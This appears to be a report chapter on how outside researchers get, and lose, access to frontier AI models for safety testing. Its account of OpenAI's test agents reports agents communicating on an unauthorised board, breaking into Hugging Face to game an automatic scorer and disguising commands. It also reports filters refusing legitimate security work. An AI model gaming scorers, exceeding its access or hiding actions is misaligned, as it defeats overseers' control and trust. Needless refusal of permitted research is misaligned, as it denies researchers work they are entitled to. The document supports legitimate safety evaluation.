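Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for tests of dangerous abilities. In the table below, a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally, and gradients show how small changes to the model would alter its output. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on the tester's own examples.

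| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) adds | AL3 (white-box) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries before release, versions without refusal training, chains of thought, filters switched off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, custom training goals, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, how safeguards work and perform | Tool settings, detailed test methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
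| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

AL1 gives a tester much more access than a customer's account, but she still has to rely on sampling. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, she needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If she can look up the probability the model assigns to each word of that answer, she can multiply those probabilities to get the chance of that exact wording with hardly any sampling. With AL2 she can also fine-tune the model on a dangerous task to better estimate the most it could do. With AL3 she can search the activations for signs that the model is holding back, or for a backdoor that ordinary questions would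 almost never trigger.

The levels are partly an attempt to interpret European rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the AI Act's obligations for the riskiest general-purpose models into practical commitments. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They also pick out several more specific terms:

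- Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their chains of thought, for monitoring after release.
- Appendix 3.3 calls for tests of whether safeguards work, including when someone is trying to defeat them.
- Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Where relevant, evaluators should also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results.

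The researchers matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. Actual access has fallen short of even the lowest level. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short test also makes other kinds of access less useful, because evaluators can't do much with a thousand pages of internal reports in five days.

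Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing safeguards could probably handle any that remain. Developers have already granted several of its elements, but some of the recipients were state agencies. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked, but a university cannot assume that either company would do the same for it.

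Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but define them differently. Raw chains of thought and system prompts fall under AL1 in the original scheme but AL2 in theirs. Because "AL1" can mean different things, an access agreement should list exactly what the tester will receive.

### Why developers hold back

Deeper access can reveal trade secrets. For example, word probabilities can help someone work out a closed model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Models shared in confidence can also leak. After Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the complete weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

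Hurel and colleagues set out such worries in the Access–Risk Matrix in their RUSI paper. They developed it with Google's support and the help of 39 experts, mainly in three online workshops between October and December 2025. The experts came from government, civil society and companies, including frontier developers, and commented on drafts between sessions. The paper gives six types of access in its summary and seven in its text, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

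The matrix sets these types against seven risks. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one, and "lingering access" means an account stays active after the project ends. The table below omits a further column on weaponisation, which the paper treats as a possible outcome of the other risks.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
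|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
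| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings also include risk that exists anyway. Querying a model is rated high for jailbreaks, but every paying customer can already query a released model, so letting an evaluator do so adds almost no risk. The matrix is more helpful for access that customers never have. The researchers rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall, which seems right.

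They call the ratings indicative and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real-world examples include a former Google employee whom prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets, and thieves who used a chatbot supplier's credentials to reach its customers' data. None involves an outside evaluator stealing a closed frontier model. The LLaMA leak comes closest, but Meta had distributed that model itself. This is somewhat reassuring, although few outsiders have ever had enough access to steal a closed frontier model.

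Most of the recommended precautions are standard in computer security. Developers can make accounts expire automatically, log each session and keep the weights in an environment from which nobody can export them. Evaluators can pass a security assessment before they start and agree to destroy data afterwards. A university laboratory with no security staff may struggle to pass the assessment, so conditions that are sensible for each project could restrict this research to a few well-funded evaluators.

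### Invited access: OpenAI after a break-in

Outside groups usually need a company's invitation to study its unreleased models or its own conduct. METR, a non-profit evaluator, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

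In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the agents found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

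The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had disguised a command it was running.

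According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Nobody could have established this through an API.

The return visits improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned a single two-day stay, but the researchers' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and their second pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited them back after each report and supplied a fuller set of transcripts for the last visit. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name. They also used about $400,000 in free API credits. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

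OpenAI chose which dates the researchers would study and excluded the later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in public, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases the report describes.

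METR also admits to a conflict that comes with any invitation. It knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested laws to compel it after serious incidents. The criticism of the scope is fair, because readers learned very little about whether OpenAI had responded well, though they learned a great deal about the agents.

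### Invited access: Anthropic and the cost of redaction

METR's next project was much longer, and outsiders can check less of it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

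METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. One index of test scores gave 1.9, but other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

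Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic left the main conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

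Readers therefore know that the estimate depends on hidden evidence, but they cannot judge whether that evidence supports 2 better than 1.4. A second opinion would be especially useful here, because METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redaction does not have to limit readers this much. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that the four companies had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted.

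The assessment revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR needed the private report to make that comparison.

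After a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, so MPs have seen no more of it than the public. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. A partial remedy would be to let a second evaluator check the analysis under the same confidentiality rules. The public would then have two independent judgements of the hidden evidence, and competitors would not need to learn anything from the process.

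### Matching questions to access

Hurel and colleagues advise evaluators to request only the access their test needs. This is more secure and gives developers fewer reasons to refuse.

Researchers need only an ordinary API account to test whether a public chatbot refuses hacking requests as reliably in Hindi as in English. They could write 200 requests, translate them and send each one ten times in each language, making 4,000 exchanges. At five cents each, the test would cost $200. They should leave the company's safeguards on, because they are testing the product that people use, and run both languages over the same few days in case the model changes. Covering 40 languages would cost $4,000, and free credits would start to matter.

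A team that wants to know whether activations can reveal deliberate underperformance needs access to a model's internals, which an API account that returns only answers wouldn't provide. The team doesn't need a developer's internal data, though. It could use a NAIRR allocation to train an open-weight model to fail a test on cue, compare the model's activations with and without the cue, and then try its detector on other open models. To find out whether the detector works on a particular closed model, the team would need AL3 access or a developer willing to run the detector itself.

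A group studying how often a developer's internal agents get round their restrictions needs a random sample of the agents' transcripts, including chains of thought. The model weights would be little help. The group also needs to define a violation before reading the transcripts. If it found 10 violations in 1,000 transcripts, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If the company picked the transcripts, these figures would be unreliable. Before starting, the group should get written permission to publish the rate and the sample size, and to disclose any important redaction. A company that insists on the power to remove the rate is offering private consultancy work, and a group that wants to inform the public should turn it down.

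## When governments and developers withdraw access

An access agreement helps only while the developer is willing and legally able to supply the model. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off access to two models, and in December Anthropic barred its customers from using Claude for one branch of security research. Both changes took effect immediately, so researchers had no time to finish their work.

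### The June shutdown

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

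This changed little for outside researchers at first, since they had never had a right to early access. But a developer that joins the scheme now chooses early users together with officials, whose main concern is protecting critical infrastructure. Those officials may not see a non-profit that studies whether a model deceives its users as very relevant. The order also directs the budget office to look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws, which could help some university laboratories.

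Ten days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The two models had been out for only a few days. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was meant for the general public. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), from The Hacker News, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

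The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had heard about a jailbreak in which a user asks Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and found that other public models could spot them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the concern. The government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders could hardly judge who was right.

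Any university studying Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, whatever its staff's nationality. The apparent cause was a jailbreak, which is awkward for researchers because finding jailbreaks is a large part of what outside red teams do. Someone who reports even a narrow one now has to consider that everyone, including her, might lose access as a result. The episode led to a scheme for reporting jailbreaks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a future directive might cut off only a laboratory's foreign members, who in many computer science departments would include a lot of the doctoral students.

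Two days after the shutdown, 54 security executives, practitioners and vendors published an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. They asked the government to lift the directive and commit to an open, scientific process for judging AI risks, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They argued that any good coding assistant can find insecure code, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 all do so. They also objected that the government was taking the best tools away from defenders.

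These arguments are in tension, because losing a model that only matches its rivals matters little. Both can hold if the jailbreak revealed an ordinary skill and Fable 5 was better than its rivals at other things. That seems plausible, though the people who wrote the letter could not have tested the model for long.

### How access came back

The Commerce Department first authorised Anthropic, on 27 June, to supply Mythos 5 only to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. A day earlier, OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government approved, after two White House offices asked it to limit the release. *Policy Pulse* reported that security researchers were not among the vetted defenders getting early access. OpenAI said GPT-5.6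 Sol scored 96.7% on the company's own cyberattack test, but independent researchers could not check that figure at the time. FAR.AI's leaderboard includes the model, so at least one outside group has tested it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, in Anthropic's app, its API and its coding tools. However, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, Fable 5 would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

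Sending some tasks to a different model could easily spoil a study that started before the shutdown. Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of a laboratory's debugging tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 60%. If the service sends 30% of the tasks to Opus 4.8, the laboratory will measure 74% in July and may wrongly conclude that Fable 5 has got worse, when the lower score comes from the tasks Fable 5 never received.

A House of Commons committee warned in a July report that foreign powers could remove British scientists' access to important technologies, and used the American restrictions as an example. It asked ministers how the country would become less dependent on foreign companies and governments. Times Higher Education covered the report in *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). A national plan would take years, so it cannot help a project already under way.

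### What happened to the state testers

The American and British testing agencies matter to outside groups partly because they publish their results. A university can compare these with its own and learn something about models it cannot test.

*Policy Pulse* reported that after the June executive order, the government told CAISI, the American centre, to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI had completed more than 40. The order contains no such instruction, and it allows agencies to share their classified assessments with researchers "as appropriate". But it puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models are dangerous and gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. The reported instruction is consistent with that change, though it fits poorly with the department's 2025 mandate for CAISI to lead unclassified tests.

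Britain's AISI kept publishing. In May it had found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. It also reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out a complete intrusion without help. For a few months, the British agency published more about American models than the American one did.

In August the White House presented the classified testing scheme to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. It announced no agreements and did not disclose how it would judge the models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The article also notes that government contracts could turn a voluntary review into something close to an industry standard.

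Keeping the test secret is reasonable, because a published test could show attackers which skills to develop and let developers train their models to pass. But outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has set its threshold sensibly. If one model counts as "covered" and its rival doesn't, a university can test both and still not know why. The scheme also excludes open models, so universities can do useful work by studying them.

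AISI's own access became uncertain in September. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Citing Politico's anonymous sources, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, that month.

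The ban did not last long. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which summarises the reports, gives no conditions for the return, so it isn't clear whether American testers still go first. The episode is discouraging for universities and non-profits, because even AISI, with government backing and a record of testing models before release, needed a minister's help to regain access.

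### The December dispute over code-breaking

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to solve them faster or get round them. Cryptographers trust an algorithm largely because many capable people have publicly tried and failed to break it, so universities do a lot of this work.

In the summer of 2026, academics and AI companies did some of this security research together. Anthropic worked with ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and the University of Haifa on CryptanalysisBench, a test of how well language models break codes. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that in one attempt to find a new attack, Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours at an estimated API cost of $100,000. The people involved mostly encouraged it to continue. Researchers outside the companies also used AI in this way. The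 security researcher Olejnik and a colleague developed a method they call "AI grinding", in which models propose many mathematical ideas and the researchers trust none of them until checked.

On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained part of the reason in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. The New York Times later identified elliptic-curve cryptography, which helps to secure banking and Bitcoin, as an area of concern.

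Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering much broader limits on AI-powered cryptography research. Its article, which appeared in The Jerusalem Post on 7 December as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, relied on two anonymous sources. The table lists these reported proposals separately from the rules that companies have announced.

| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 | Who it would affect |
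|---|---|---|
| More safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography | Announced by OpenAI and Anthropic | Users of their commercial and internal models |
| Ban on using Claude to develop such attacks | In force at Anthropic since 8 December | All customers |
| Pauses in cryptography research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Press reports | Company researchers |
| Security clearances for sensitive work | Reported NSA proposal | People in the AI industry, possibly others |
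| NSA gets a first look at significant findings | Reported NSA proposal | Unclear |
| Limits on what commercial users can ask of models | Reported NSA proposal | Customers, including universities |
| Code-breaking ability reserved for government institutions and national laboratories | Suggested by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith | Potentially everyone else |

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. In its reply on 8 December, the NSA did not directly address the report about clearances. It said it works with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied wanting to slow technological progress.

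Anthropic's ban, which already affects academics, prohibits using Claude to find new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. CBS News's *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* (2026) reported that the safeguards took effect immediately on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers can still use Claude to add encryption to an app or fix a bug in cryptographic code. TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026) reported that the ban also covers post-quantum algorithms and applies even to security researchers whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic admits that the safeguards may also block legitimate work on new encryption schemes and number theory.

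The company expects its safeguards to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 Opus sessions. That rate is a poor guide to the effect on cryptographers, because there are so few of them. If Opus handled ten million sessions in a week, the safeguards could affect up to 600. If cryptographers started only 1,000 of those sessions, the safeguards could affect more than half of theirs.

In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, writes that frontier models were refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic research, sometimes with work they would have assisted only weeks earlier. He does not give a number or name the models, so his account is a warning sign rather than a measurement. A laboratory could measure the problem by running the same 200 harmless cryptography questions through several models every month and publishing the refusal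 rates.

### The arguments about restriction

Attackers could use a new code-breaking method before anyone has repaired the systems it affects. This problem is worse for cryptography than for most software, because a company can often fix a faulty program in days, while replacing an encryption algorithm means changing every system that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their own moves to post-quantum cryptography to take several years, and now hope to finish in the first half of 2027. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption.

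Keeping the findings secret may not be enough if any customer can ask a similar model to rediscover them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company wanted to make Claude as hard as possible to misuse while giving defenders more powerful AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide how people do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but argues that engineers need the same models to understand the weaknesses, find vulnerable systems and design replacements, so strict safeguards could delay repairs. He expects large companies such as Google to negotiate exceptions, leaving start-ups and independent researchers with weaker tools. He thinks some academics would eventually move to Europe and others would do secret work inside AI companies. He fears this could give the NSA the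 control over independent cryptography research that it has sought at various times for half a century.

*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case with two historical examples. The first is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. The second is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption keys. The NSA secretly influenced the official standard for it, and the American standards body withdrew the algorithm after this became public.

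Both examples show why the NSA should not be the only judge of cryptography. It protects American secrets but also reads other people's, so it sometimes gains from a weakness that the public would want repaired. The examples are weaker evidence that researchers should publish every attack immediately. Blaze was examining a proposed system, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people already depend on. Castro himself recommends responsible disclosure alongside open research, which would allow researchers to delay publishing a dangerous result.

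The case for limiting public models is much stronger if a novice can get a new attack out of one in an afternoon than if it takes an expert weeks. If only experts can do it, banning them mostly removes people who would have reported the attack. The companies probably have evidence on how much skill is needed, but they have not published it.

The ban on studying post-quantum algorithms is the hardest part to justify. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in July, argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because the world was still choosing and adopting new algorithms. Finding a flaw now could spare everyone a second migration. Anthropic has itself published research on a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but outside cryptographers can no longer use Claude to look for a stronger version of the attack.

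The joint statement makes a similar point, citing another cryptographer, Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic introduced its ban three days later. For an academic without a comparable model, the ban has much the same effect as a restriction on research in general, though Anthropic could reply that it was restricting only its customers. A better rule would let vetted academics continue if they agreed to report serious findings privately and delay publication.

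### When a filter refuses legitimate work

Researchers can also lose the use of a model without any announcement when an automated filter misclassifies their work as an attack. In July, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform's security staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, so the staff moved the analysis to an open-weight model on their own machines, as disclose.io recounts in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

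A filter can mistake security research for misuse because it receives the text of a request but not the contract that authorised the work. An incident responder might paste in a malicious program and ask what it does and how it got past the defences. An attacker who wants to improve the program could send the same message. Draft guidance from the American standards body, which disclose.io quotes, acknowledges that security research and misuse "may not be easily distinguished" without more context.

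Developers can supply some of that context by verifying users in advance. Anthropic directs people whose security work it has blocked to its Cyber Verification Program. The program has three levels of access, all of which include recent Mythos models, and independent researchers can apply for one of them, Defense Access. This is an improvement on June, when only a small approved group could use Mythos 5. But verification takes time, which limits its use in an emergency, and the cryptography ban still applies to verified users. Unaffiliated researchers are still likely to be refused most often, because no institution can vouch for them. Disclose.io also suspects that new state AI laws will give developers another reason to keep their filters strict.

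Filters also distort measurements. Suppose a model is given 100 hacking tasks, solves 40, fails 40 and has 20 blocked by a filter. Its score is 40% for the product as sold, but 50% on the tasks it was able to attempt. A paper that reports only the first figure could make the model seem less capable than it is. Researchers should publish both figures and explain how they distinguished blocked tasks from failed ones.

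### Keeping a project alive

A group can protect itself by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers. It should download the model before the study starts, note the exact version and run a small pilot on it alongside the closed model. Otherwise it may discover only when it loses access that the fallback doesn't work with the test software or needs hardware the university doesn't own. A second closed model from another American company is a less reliable fallback. It would have helped in June, but in December OpenAI and Anthropic announced new safeguards together.

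Switching models works better for some questions than for others. The Hugging Face staff needed an analysis of their logs and did not care which model produced it. A laboratory studying whether long conversations weaken a model's refusals could also switch, if it reports clearly which model it tested. A study of whether Fable 5 is safe enough for hospitals could not switch, because testing an open model would not show how safe Fable 5 is. Such a study should collect its most important data first, in case it loses access.

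Saving outputs protects completed work if a team loses access to a model. The team should keep every answer and refusal, along with the full prompt, the settings and a list of any tools the model used. If a reviewer later objects to the scoring, the team can rescore the saved answers without the model. The team won't be able to ask new questions, so it's worth running a few extra variations while access lasts.

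The record of versions should also show which model answered each request, where the service reports it. In July, this would have let a laboratory separate Fable 5's answers from Opus 4.8's. Repeating a short, fixed set of test questions every week can reveal changes that the developer hasn't announced. If the scores shift suddenly, the team should treat results from before and after the shift as separate samples until it knows why.

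The order of the experiments also matters. Suppose a team plans to give 400 tasks to each of three models. If it finishes one model before starting the next, a shutdown could leave it with no results for the third. It could instead divide the tasks into ten mixed batches of 40 and run each batch on all three models before starting the next batch. If it lost access after six batches, it would still have results from 240 tasks per model. For a model that solves half of them, the margin of error would grow from about 4.9 percentage points to 6.3, still small enough to detect a large difference between the models.

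## Legal risk and protection for researchers

A team with saved outputs and a spare model can keep working if it loses access to a developer's service, but it has a harder problem if the developer objects to the study itself. Testing a model without the developer's consent can breach the contract governing the account and may, in some circumstances, lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Losing the account is by far the best documented of these risks.

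### What can go wrong

Customers who open an account accept the developer's terms of service, which usually require them to follow a usage policy. These policies generally forbid jailbreaks and requests for harmful material, both of which a red team needs to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It omits most details to protect the researchers.

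The case they describe is a study by Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the study without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is partly his own complaint. Harrington and Vermeulen also found that few developers had adequate appeals processes.

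A developer could also sue for breach of contract. Midjourney warned in its terms at the time that if customers knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Open-weight models come with contracts too, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property.

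The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows prosecutions and private lawsuits over access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised. It has no exemption for research. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. As *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains, people who already have access are not liable merely for using it in ways the owner dislikes. A paying customer who asks a chatbot forbidden questions therefore probably has a good defence, although the Court did not limit the law to bypassing technical barriers. A prompt injection that makes an agent open another customer's files looks much more like ordinary hacking. How the law applies to attacks on AI is still an open question.

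Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can sue violators, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime.

A developer's consent does not remove every legal risk. Longpre and colleagues point out that some images are illegal to generate for any purpose. Trade-secret law may pose another risk. *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026 that a federal judge had ordered published research on an iPhone exploit to be deleted on trade-secret grounds. That case did not involve AI, but a researcher who extracts a model's hidden instructions might face a similar claim.

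Fear of these consequences can change what people study. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard that researchers might choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or share findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues spoke only to people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they could not estimate how many others had given up.

### Protection in American law

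In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

This is only a charging policy. The department states that the policy creates no right enforceable in court, so a defendant could not have a case dismissed because a prosecutor had ignored it. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

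The words "security flaw" also limit what the policy covers. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women has found a serious fault, but probably not a security flaw. HackerOne (2025), which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, told the White House science office that the policy does not explicitly cover AI red teaming for such harms. It had already asked the Justice Department to add them. HackerOne would benefit commercially from more testing, but its reading of the policy seems right.

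The Copyright Office reviews temporary exemptions to section 1201 every three years. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but it offers no defence under other laws, including the CFAA. In 2024 the Office refused to add an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had supported an exemption for AI research. The head of the Copyright Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201 (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). This makes sense, since a copyright exemption would not require OpenAI to restore a researcher's account.

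The refusal did limited damage because the Copyright Office also clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes this clarification as a partial success. The remaining gap in protection affects people who would need to break encryption to study something other than security, such as bias.

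The next review began in June 2026. In October the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The one left out covers the repair of medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue. The Office sorted requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence was due on 7 December, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a laboratory planning a study for spring 2027 cannot count on new protection from this review.

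### The British draft defence

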